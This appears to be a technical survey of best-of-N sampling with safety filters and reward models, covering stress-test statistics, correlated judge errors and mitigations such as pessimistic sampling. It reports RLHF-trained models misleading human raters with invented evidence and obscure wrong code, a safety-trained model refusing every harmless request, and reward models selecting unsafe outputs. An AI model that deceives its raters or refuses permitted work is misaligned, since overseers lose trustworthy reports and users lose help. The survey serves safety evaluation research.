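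Some of this preference was for length. The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rate against human summaries by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. The extra length wasn't necessarily padding, since the models improved most in how much of the post's important content they covered. A simple preference rating doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so Stiennon and colleagues also asked about coverage, accuracy and coherence separately.

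Raters also need to share the researchers' idea of quality. In an earlier project, raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters closely, answered their questions and monitored their work. These raters agreed with the researchers about which of two short summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

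When Stiennon and colleagues optimised against the reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose at first but eventually fell under much heavier optimisation. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern using a gold model in place of human raters, and the match makes that substitute more credible. However, nobody rated Stiennon's summaries for safety, and heavy optimisation could make text worse without making it dangerous.

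### Safety training that produces refusals

Mu and colleagues had people judge both safety and needless refusal, and found that a model could do perfectly on safety while refusing too many harmless requests. They compared three language models trained by reinforcement learning. The first used only preferences about helpfulness, and the second added human preferences about safety. The third combined the helpfulness reward with a rule-based reward, in which a language model checks each answer for specific features, such as an apology or a judgemental tone.

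The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policies well. They saw the answers in random order, without knowing which model had written each one. They labeled 283 of the prompts as ones the model should comply with and 70 as ones it should refuse.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% |
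| Helpfulness plus rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety preferences gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. Finding no unsafe answers on 353 prompts does not rule out a true unsafe rate of nearly 1%.

An earlier, far worse version refused every safe request in the evaluation set and so also achieved a "perfect" safety score. The researchers traced this to the training comparisons. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal ranked as a bad answer, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but this was enough to make the model refuse everything after reinforcement learning. They corrected the data by adding a poorly ranked refusal to each safe request.

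Best-of-N with that first reward model would probably have done less damage, because it could select a refusal only if the sampler had written one. A safety filter could still raise the share of refusals among the candidates. Suppose the sampler refuses a harmless but sensitive question 20% of the time, and the filter accepts every refusal but blocks half of the real answers. Refusals then make up a third of the accepted outputs. A reward model that values helpfulness would usually pick one of the answers that passed, which would be better for the user because the question is harmless.

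The study also shows why human judges are worth the expense. Mu and colleagues used three automatic judges to score the same answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For the helpfulness-only model, their own rule-based judge classified 69% of the answers as free of unsafe content, compared with 74% for OpenAI's moderation model and 86% for Llama Guard 2. For each of the two models with safety training, the three percentages were within about a point of each other. The results differed most for the model that produced the most unsafe text, and we can't tell from these figures alone which judge was right.

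### Whether optimised text misleads raters

Human judgement can also get worse under selection if the text that earns a high reward also has the mistakes that are hardest to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for judgements of correctness. People evaluated outputs that two language models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

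For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the story in front of them. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The training rewards came from two reward models for the stories and two simple tests for the programs.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after | Rater error, before and after |
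|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After training, the outputs were hardly any more correct, but raters approved more of them. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong on 58.5% of the story questions, which is worse than guessing between two answers. They put in at least as much effort as before training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

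In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code used to train these models. They found that the reward models for the story task were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the language model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. For the programming task, it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

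Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it.

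Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real people can't check a long document for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't mention this choice and presented its training as standard practice.

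The critique weakens the claim about how often this happens more than the claim that it can happen. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original raters did accept more wrong answers. Given the critique, the experiment shows that people can be misled by text that a model has learned to write for a judge without access to the evidence. How often this happens when the judge has the evidence remains an open question.

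This suggests that the safety risk depends on the type of harm. A reward model and a rater can both recognise a threat or a slur from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge or careful checking to tell that a dose is too high or that a program contains a security flaw. Best-of-N, which doesn't retrain the sampler, is also less likely than reinforcement learning to produce misleading text.

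Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary continuations but on 10.2% of those that contractors had written to get past the classifier, which suggests that people find text from a search for errors harder to label. Ranking by a reward model doesn't target the classifier's errors, so the increase in disagreement under filter-then-rank could be much smaller.

### What a human study of filter-then-rank would have to measure

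None of these studies measured how people rated the safety of filter-then-rank outputs as N grew. Redwood's raters judged text that was filtered but not ranked by a reward model. Raters in the other studies judged models trained by reinforcement learning, with no safety filter choosing among their outputs.

A direct test could reuse Wachi and colleagues' design, including its random control, but replace the HarmBench classifier with human raters. One group would judge each selected output against the written policy without knowing N or the selection method. A second group would compare it with an ordinary accepted output and mark evasion, padding and needless refusals. Separate groups are preferable because someone who has just labelled an answer unsafe may be reluctant to call it the better one.

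The study would also have to measure how often raters miss unsafe outputs at each N. Suppose the true unsafe rate rises from 9% at N = 1 to 13% at N = 256, but raters catch 80% of unsafe outputs at N = 1 and only 50% at N = 256, because the selected answers look more polished. They would then report unsafe rates of 7.2% and 6.5%, so a real increase would look like a small improvement. To detect this, experts without a time limit could recheck a random sample of the outputs that raters had passed.

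The number of ratings needed depends on the prompts. The HarmBench classifier recorded a rise from 9.1% to 13.4% with Beaver. A study would need about 840 prompts at each N to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise of that size. Rating the same prompts at both values of N could reduce that number. On ordinary prompts with contamination as low as Redwood's, raters would read about 50,000 randomly chosen outputs for every unsafe one they found. An affordable study would therefore need to use mostly difficult prompts for the safety ratings. It would still need ordinary prompts for the other two questions, because a system that refuses everything would pass the safety test at every N.

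## When a best-of-N stress test is uninformative

A pass carries no information if the system was certain to pass, whatever the quality of its classifier. For a test to be informative, a failure must be much likelier if the classifier is fragile than if it is robust, and a pass much likelier if it is robust. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass, if robust) / P(pass, if fragile)

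A likelihood ratio of 20 turns even odds that the classifier is robust into odds of 20 to 1. A ratio close to 1 should barely change anyone's estimate. "Fragile" here means fragile under this search, because a best-of-N test is always a test of a classifier together with a reward model.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the sampler's outputs is a false acceptance, that the classifier accepts nearly everything else, and that developers test 500 prompts. In the fragile case, the reward model always ranks false acceptances above other outputs. In the robust case, its ranking doesn't depend on whether an output is a false acceptance, so the selected output is unsafe 1 time in 10,000, as with random choice.

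With N = 64, there are 32,000 candidates. In the fragile case, the system passes only if none of them is a false acceptance, which has probability 0.9999^32,000, or about 0.04. In the robust case, it passes with probability 0.9999^500, or about 0.95. A pass is about 23 times as likely if the system is robust. With N = 4, there are only 2,000 candidates, and even the fragile system passes 82% of the time.

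| N | Pass if fragile | Pass if robust | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 23 | 20 |

The last column shows how strongly at least one failure indicates fragility. If the odds start even, the chance of fragility is 46% after a pass with N = 4 and 4% after a pass with N = 64. With N = 4, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because the robust system rarely fails.

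The likelihood ratio of a pass is roughly e^(p × number of prompts × (N − 1)), where p is the false acceptance rate per sample. More prompts can therefore make up for a small N, but at N = 4 the developers would need about 10,500 prompts to match the N = 64 test.

The fragile case is also extreme. If the reward model ranked half of the false acceptances first and the other half last, the ratio at N = 64 would fall from 23 to 4.7. Developers should decide how strong an effect they need to detect before choosing how many prompts to test.

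### Almost no unsafe outputs in the pool

If p were one in a million, the ratio at N = 64 would be 1.03, and the test would be uninformative. Wachi and colleagues tested the limiting case in their toy problem by removing all the unsafe accepted outputs, and the unsafe rate was zero for every selection method at every N.

To check for this, developers can label a random sample of candidates before any filtering or ranking. If the labellers find no unsafe output among n independent candidates, the true unsafe rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A rate of 3/n would produce n safe outputs in a row with probability (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about e^−3, or 5%. Three thousand candidates with no unsafe output therefore give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. They would not show whether the pool contains unsafe outputs at the 1-in-10,000 rate of the worked example.

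By the same rule, no failures on 500 prompts means the system returns unsafe outputs on fewer than about 0.6% of such prompts. How tightly this result limits the classifier's false acceptances depends on the reward model. If the reward model would have ranked any false acceptance first, the result is evidence about all 32,000 candidates and limits p to about 1 in 10,000. If its ranking is unrelated to whether an output is a false acceptance, the result is evidence about only the 500 selected outputs, and the limit is 64 times weaker.

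Many published tests are too small for either purpose. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items and that some studies use as few as 40. If a test of 40 prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. The paper also shows that uncertainty is large when about half of the attacks succeed. For example, 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 42% to 58%.

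Sampling more outputs per prompt doesn't make up for having too few prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 ever leads to an unsafe output, a set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, and then the system passes at any N.

Adding known unsafe outputs to the pool is a useful control. It shows whether the filter accepts them and where the reward model ranks them, but not how often the sampler would generate them. Developers can also run a separate test at a looser threshold to get more false acceptances to study, though the additional ones may be milder and may receive different rewards.

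### A reward model that doesn't favour the errors

The unsafe rate fell with Skywork and rose with Beaver on the same accepted outputs, so a developer who had tried only Skywork could have credited the filter with a drop caused by the ranking.

Wachi and colleagues propose using the upper tails as a diagnostic, by estimating how many safe and unsafe accepted outputs to expect above each reward level in N draws. If, as N grows, the expected number of unsafe outputs passes a fixed value, such as 1, while the expected number of safe outputs is still well below it, ranking should amplify the filter's errors. If the expected number of safe outputs passes that value first, ranking should not amplify them, at least over the range of N covered by the data.

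This needs many false acceptances with high rewards. With only a few dozen, a cruder check is to calculate, for each one, the percentage of safe accepted outputs for the same prompt that have a lower reward. If false acceptances and safe accepted outputs tended to get similar rewards, these percentages would average 50%. For 30 false acceptances on different prompts, the standard error of that average is about 5 percentage points, so an average of 65% would be fairly strong evidence that false acceptances tend to get higher rewards. The average can still mislead at large N, where only the outputs with the highest rewards matter.

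### Too small a search, or too few labels

Developers can calculate the likelihood ratio before running the test, as in the worked example, using the rate of false acceptances they most want to rule out. The test's N should be at least as large as the product's. One large pool of responses per prompt is enough to estimate the unsafe rate at every smaller N, which also shows whether the rate was still changing near the largest N.

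Even a careful statistical method can be uninformative when there is too little data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives a guaranteed upper limit on how far a panel of reward models can overrate the answer it selects, and tests it on answers to school mathematics problems, which can be checked exactly. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimate it applied to was 0.017. Every limit was therefore at the top of the possible range, so the observed errors were certain to fall within it in all 855 settings. Afrin and Shihab call the result "valid but uninformative" and estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

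A best-of-N test is also uninformative when every sample is wrong. In another of their tasks, one sampler was so weak at programming that none of its programs passed the tests. Any reward model would have selected a wrong program every time, so the task couldn't distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

### A filter that accepts almost nothing

A filter can pass a best-of-N stress test by accepting so few outputs that the reward model rarely has a choice. Suppose that the filter accepts 1% of outputs and N is 64. On 53% of prompts, no output survives and the system abstains. On another 34%, exactly one output survives, and the system returns it regardless of its reward. The reward model chooses between outputs on only the remaining 13%, so a test on 500 prompts measures the effect of ranking on about 67 of them.

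The acceptance and abstention rates together show whether the reward model had too few accepted outputs to choose from, but the share of prompts with at least two accepted outputs shows this more directly. A larger N solves the problem if the product can support it. Lowering the threshold also gives the reward model more choice, but it tests a different filter.

### Prompts or settings unlike those in use

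Many safety studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. All N outputs for a prompt are then identical, so best-of-N selection has no effect. Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on attacks, although chatbots usually sample. They note that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding can still produce harmful text a significant share of the time in ordinary use.

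Smaller differences in setup matter too. The measured success rate of one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and permitted characters. It fell to 47% without the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. The results of a best-of-N test could shift by similar amounts, in either direction, for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

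The test prompts may also differ from real ones. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common benchmarks consist mostly of short, repetitive, single requests in English. A filter could do well on these and badly on a long conversation in another language. Developers can check for this by running the test pipeline on a sample of real prompts and comparing the acceptance rate and the spread of rewards with those from the benchmark. Very different figures suggest that the test results don't apply to real use, though similar figures don't prove that they do.

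### A judge with the filter's blind spots

Suppose that 10% of the selected outputs are unsafe. These have all passed the filter, so if the judge misses 80% of the unsafe outputs that the filter also misses, it will report 2%. If it missed only 20% of them, as it does for unsafe outputs in general, it would report 8%. The judge's accuracy on a public benchmark would not show how often it misses the same outputs as the filter.

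Language models share enough errors that anyone who uses one to check another should worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on factual answers, not safety, using the most accurate model from one provider as the judge. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own provider.

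Choosing a judge from another company may help less than this suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on several human preference datasets, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A more capable judge may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Models built for scoring may not be independent of language-model judges either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between the two kinds of grader, though it tested only two scoring models.

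Adding judges runs into the same limit. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab's formula for their worth in independent judges is:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The paper did not test a safety task, so the figures for safety judges could be better or worse.

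*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the closest evidence on safety, compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 outputs from attacks on four open models. The judges included Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, which Wachi and colleagues used as the filter and the judge, respectively, in their main experiment. On a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests ranged from about 45% for one model to 58% for another. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Judges that scored 51–59% overall scored as low as 17% on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged.

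These accuracies are probably lower than the judges would achieve in a typical best-of-N test. People labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges' agreement on wrong answers is the more relevant finding, because outputs that pass a safety filter are also selected and difficult to judge.

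Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an output by 2 points, the scores are exactly what they would be if the output were 2 points better. Disagreement between judges reveals only errors they don't share, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about the output's true quality.

A single outside judge isn't enough either, because its random errors look the same in the data as an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside judges with independent errors can distinguish these cases, and Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the judges work differently, such as an exact check and a language model. Two language models can be a poor substitute. In Afrin and Shihab's study, two outside reward models from different families agreed moderately on mathematics (a rank correlation of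 0.42) but tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders (−0.21).

Safety rarely has an exact check, so the practical diagnostic is to have people read a random sample of the selected outputs that the judge classified as safe. If they find nothing unsafe in 300, fewer than about 1% of the outputs the judge passes are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues had no human labels, and their filter and judge are both fine-tuned Llama models, though of different generations. Errors shared by the two models could therefore have made the reported unsafe rates too low or distorted how those rates rise with N.

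### Failures that say little about the classifier

A judge can also flag safe outputs as unsafe. If it does this for 1% of safe outputs, a test on 500 prompts produces five false alarms on average, and a rule that allows no failures would reject a perfect filter 99% of the time. In the worked example, the fragile system returns only about three unsafe outputs at N = 64, so false alarms would outnumber real failures.

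False alarms accumulate much faster in tests that judge every output and count a success if any is flagged. At N = 64, the same 1% error rate gives a 47% chance of at least one false alarm per prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with best-of-N jailbreaking, which searches for an output that a judge calls harmful. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

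The correction multiplies the share of flagged outputs by the judge's precision, which is the proportion of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. Precision can change with N, because selection changes the outputs. Suppose people confirmed 90% of the flags at N = 1 in the Beaver experiment but only 60% at N = 256. The reported rise from 9.1% to 13.4% would then become a slight fall, from 8.2% to 8.0%. Nobody has measured these precisions, so this possibility justifies collecting labels but not rejecting the result.

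Precision also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people rechecked 500 safety labels from a language model judge. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, apparently because they mentioned sensitive topics, and had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones, so 81% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, but only 1% of responses unsafe, about 7% of its flags would be right.

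False alarms are easy to find because a good filter leaves few flagged outputs, and people can reread them all. Harmful outputs that the filter missed are harder to find because they are mixed in with everything that passed. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 judgements by hand for any new attack or defence. This would catch large errors like the ones they found when they ran two popular judges on more than five million outputs and the measured success rates for some attacks differed by up to 25 percentage points. But 100 judgements are too few for a test that depends on differences of a percentage point or two.

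Human labellers can't settle every case, because the policy may not say what counts as unsafe. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 deliberately difficult responses and then discussed their disagreements. Only 132 were still clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the rest were ambiguous or only partly complied with the request. On those 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

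Policies also differ in ways that could change a test's result. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work or it gave only a partial answer with many caveats. Under a narrower definition of harm, many of those answers would pass. The subject also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

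Redwood's injury classifier had clear rules by comparison, but its failures were still hard to interpret. Contractors searching for errors were told to get the injury score as low as they could, so they wrote passages at the edge of the definition of injury. In an example Redwood Research calls typical, a character's remark about making something look easy "yesterday" implies that someone's throat was slit the day before. Accepting this passage is a different kind of error from accepting an explicit killing, and reporting clear and borderline violations separately distinguishes the two.

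Redwood Research also came to see many of the failures as comprehension errors. Its small classifier could let an injury through because it failed to recognize that the scene involved one, and a much larger classifier might have caught it. Redwood concluded that better scores from larger models would have taught it little about alignment, which was what it wanted to study. A company using the small classifier would still need to know about these failures, but they are weak evidence about whether a filter of this kind can work. Running a larger classifier on the same failures is an easy way to find out which ones are due to size.

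### Whether a search can find what the classifier can't recognise

In 2022, Redwood's researchers gave a reason to expect one kind of search to find nothing. They had considered training a language model to write injurious passages that the classifier would accept, and decided against it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The writer and the classifier start from the same pretrained model.
2. They therefore begin with roughly the same knowledge.
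3. If the writer can learn to produce some set of injurious passages reliably, that knowledge is enough to tell that the passages are injurious.
4. With equivalent training data, the classifier could have learned to recognise them too.
5. So none of the passages should get past the classifier.

The first premise was a prediction about future systems, since Redwood's own writer and classifier came from different pretrained models. The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is the weakest, because a classifier doesn't necessarily learn everything it could have learned. Redwood's classifier failed to learn from most of the difficult examples in its own training data. A writer trained against a fixed classifier also gets information about which passages fool the classifier, which the classifier itself never had. The argument works better as a claim about where repeated retraining would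 end up than about any particular classifier. The researchers said that the idea might be worth testing, but later added that this and related questions were subtler than they had thought, and that they no longer fully stood by what they had written.

The argument applies poorly to best-of-N. Its third premise is about a writer that produces the errors reliably, but a best-of-N sampler needs to produce one only once in N tries. The sampler can write a dangerous dose by chance, as it might get any other number wrong, without having learned anything about which doses are dangerous, so it has no such knowledge for the classifier to share.

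The reward model then selects the output, and it usually has a different training history from both the sampler and the classifier. It can select an unsafe output without recognising it as unsafe, because it may score the output highly for some other reason, such as a confident and complete answer. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, even the first premise of the shared-knowledge argument fails, because the sampler is a Qwen model and the classifier is a Llama model. A developer can't use that argument to predict or explain a pass.

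If a reward model consistently favours one kind of false acceptance, those outputs must share a feature that a model can detect, so a classifier trained on enough labelled examples should be able to learn it. False acceptances selected only by luck have no such shared feature. The same argument implies that a filter and a judge built from the same pretrained model would have some of the same gaps, so the judge would be more likely to miss the filter's errors and give it a false pass.

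### What a sound test reports

A reader can rule out most of these problems with five measurements. The last column shows what Wachi and colleagues' main experiment provides.

| Measurement | Problem it exposes | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates in the pool, before and after filtering | The search had nothing to find | 9.1% of accepted outputs at N = 1, according to a classifier |
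| Acceptance rate, with abstentions | The reward model had little or no choice | 83% accepted on the calibration prompts |
| Unsafe rate for a random choice among accepted outputs | Contamination mistaken for amplification | Yes, from the same pool |
| Results with at least two reward models | A result that depends on one ranking | Beaver and Skywork |
| Independent labels on the selected outputs | Shared blind spots and false alarms | A second classifier, but no human labels |

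## Ways to reduce unsafe selections

Developers can reduce unsafe selections by improving the filter, changing the reward model, limiting how strongly the system favours the top-ranked output, or retraining the sampler. Researchers have tested versions of all four, though often on mathematics problems or film reviews rather than on safety.

### A stricter or retrained filter

Wachi and colleagues use the classifier's mean squared error, e², to bound the rates of false acceptances and false rejections at any threshold. The true score is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. At a threshold b, every false acceptance has an error of at least b, so false acceptances can make up at most e²/b² of the sampler's outputs. Every false rejection has an error above 1 − b, so false rejections can make up at most e²/(1 − b)² of the outputs. The figures below assume that e² is 0.01.

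| Threshold | False acceptances, at most | False rejections, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 barely improves the first guarantee and makes the second one useless. A real classifier may do much better than these guarantees. Wachi and colleagues report their main language-model results at a single threshold, 0.95, so the actual trade-off for Llama Guard is unknown.

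A stricter threshold lowers contamination, the unsafe share of accepted outputs before ranking, only if it blocks a larger proportion of the unsafe outputs than of the safe ones. Suppose a filter accepts 100 outputs, two of them unsafe, and a stricter setting accepts 50, one of them unsafe. Contamination is still 2%, and the effect on ranking is about the same as halving N. Safe and unsafe outputs have overlapping scores in practice, but they did not in Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, where all the safe accepted outputs had a safety score of 0.95 and all the unsafe ones 0.90. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 would have removed every false acceptance without rejecting any of those safe outputs.

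Developers could also retrain the classifier on errors found through selection. They would run filter-then-rank on new prompts, have people label the returned outputs, add these to the training data and repeat. This directs the labelling towards errors that users would see, but it may not find them much faster than labelling single draws would. With Beaver, outputs selected at N = 256 were unsafe only about 1.5 times as often as single draws.

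The classifier's training data should include both the safe and unsafe outputs that selection returns. If most of the new unsafe examples are full answers and most of the safe examples are refusals, the classifier could learn to block full answers, even safe ones, which would increase false rejections.

Redwood's injury classifier is the closest test of retraining, although people wrote the extra training examples and no reward model selected them. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) cites it as a case where training on adversarial examples improved a classifier. Redwood's later assessment was less favourable, but the retraining barely changed how much raters liked the filtered stories.

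### A reward model that ranks false acceptances low

Replacing Beaver with Skywork roughly halved the unsafe rate at N = 256 without adding any false rejections. Even a perfect ranking could not have lowered the rate below 1.6%, the share of cases in which the filter accepted only unsafe outputs.

A developer choosing a reward model this way would need to check it on ordinary prompts too. A model that ranks refusals first on harmful requests might also do so on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

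### Small batches with an option to reject everything

An ordinary reward model can rank answers but can't tell whether the best one is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting annotators reject all the answers they see. If R is an answer's reward, the model of their choices becomes:

P(annotator picks answer i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + the sum of exp(R_j) over all the answers shown)

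The 1 stands for the option of rejecting everything, which has a reward of 0. An annotator who sees a single answer with a reward of 0 is therefore equally likely to accept or reject it, and one who sees an answer with a reward of 1 accepts it 73% of the time. Zero now has a meaning, so the system can use it as a threshold.

In the strict version of Rho and Lee's method, the system draws 16 outputs and returns the best if its reward exceeds 0.599. Otherwise it draws 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if that reward exceeds 0.748. If neither check succeeds, it can reject everything. The threshold rises because the highest of many scores is more likely to be an overestimate. To set the thresholds, Rho and Lee collected rewards on prompts for which the sampler rarely wrote anything acceptable. If 90% of single outputs on those prompts scored below 0, the threshold for 16 outputs would be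 the score that 99.3% of single outputs fall below, so that the best of 16 would also fail 90% of the time.

They tested this by having Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, continue film reviews. An output counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. The same classifier, with added noise, simulated the annotators. Each method in the table could draw up to 32 outputs per prompt.

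| Method | Unacceptable outputs accepted | Acceptable outputs rejected | Unacceptable share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 74 | 12.0% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 73 | 13.0% |
| Two batches of 16, rising thresholds | 63 | 548 | 5.6% |

The stricter thresholds caused the fall in wrong acceptances from 210 to 63, since batches with a threshold of 0 did no better than best-of-32. They also caused 474 more wrong rejections, about three for each wrong acceptance avoided. Using batches with a threshold of 0 cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000, while Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.

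The experiment didn't measure safety. A minimum reward would also do little against the kind of amplification that Beaver caused, because it blocks outputs with low rewards, and the unsafe outputs selected under Beaver are the ones Beaver scores highest.

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

The simplest way to limit selection is to use a smaller N, but this gives up reward and makes the system abstain more often. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which keeps N large but limits how likely any one output can become:

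1. Draw N outputs and discard those that the safety filter blocks. If none remains, abstain.
2. Clip the remaining rewards to a fixed range. With a range of 0 to 4, for example, a reward of 9 counts as 4.
3. Give each output the weight (r − λ)/β, where r is its clipped reward, or a weight of zero if that number is negative. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
4. Pick one output at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

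An output's weight is the probability that the system returns it divided by the probability that a random choice among the accepted outputs would return it. The developer sets β, which makes the choice nearly random when it is large and nearly the same as filter-then-rank when it is small.

In the earlier five-candidate example, the filter accepted A, B and C, with rewards of 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9, and C was unsafe. With β = 1 and a clipping range of 0 to 4, λ is 0.13 and the weights are 0.27, 0.97 and 1.77. The system then returns C 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three and 100% for filter-then-rank. It returns C 38% of the time with β = 5 and 100% of the time with β = 0.2.

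### A bound that doesn't depend on N

If κ is the contamination for a prompt and S is the width of the clipping range, Wachi and colleagues prove that, whenever the system returns something:

unsafe rate ≤ κ + √((S/β) × κ(1 − κ))

In the proof, clipping limits how far any reward can lie above λ, so no weight can exceed 1 + S/β. Since the weights average 1, their variance is at most S/β. The unsafe share can differ from κ only if the weights are unequal, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the limit on their variance also limits that difference. N doesn't affect this limit because the largest possible weight is the same however many outputs the system draws. But under filter-then-rank, the winning output's weight equals the number of accepted outputs, which grows with N.

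The limit on the weights also gives a simpler bound, κ(1 + S/β), which is tighter when contamination is low. In the toy problem, κ is 2.5% and S is 4. With β = 1, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is 34% under the published formula and 12.5% under the simpler one. The table compares the simpler bound with simulated rates at N = 8,192.

| Selection rule | Highest unsafe rate allowed | Simulated unsafe rate |
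|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 1 | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.1 | 100% | 4.2% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.02 | 100% | 15.2% |
| Filter-then-rank | 100% | 99.96% |

With β = 1, the rate of unsafe selections stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N and was mostly below the contamination. Gentle weighting depends on rewards across the whole range, and in this problem safe outputs have higher rewards on average. Unsafe outputs are overrepresented only at the very top of the ranking. The average true reward stayed near 0.79.

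Pessimistic sampling can't remove contamination, because it doesn't use any information about which accepted outputs are unsafe. If β is so large that the choice is random, the unsafe rate is κ, which was 57% for the difficult prompt described earlier.

### Where pessimistic sampling did worse

The limit keeps the unsafe rate from rising far above κ, but it also prevents a good reward model from lowering the rate far below κ.

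In the language-model experiment, Wachi and colleagues set β to 1 and used the calibration prompts to set the clipping range. With Beaver, the unsafe rate of pessimistic sampling was closer to that of a random choice than the unsafe rate of filter-then-rank was. Pessimistic sampling also gained less of Beaver's reward than filter-then-rank did, and it lost less quality as judged by gpt-5-mini.

With Skywork, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe outputs 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for filter-then-rank. Skywork tended to rank safe outputs first, and pessimistic sampling followed that ranking less closely. The gap is roughly 13 of the 714 prompts, so its exact size is uncertain, but its direction matches the theory.

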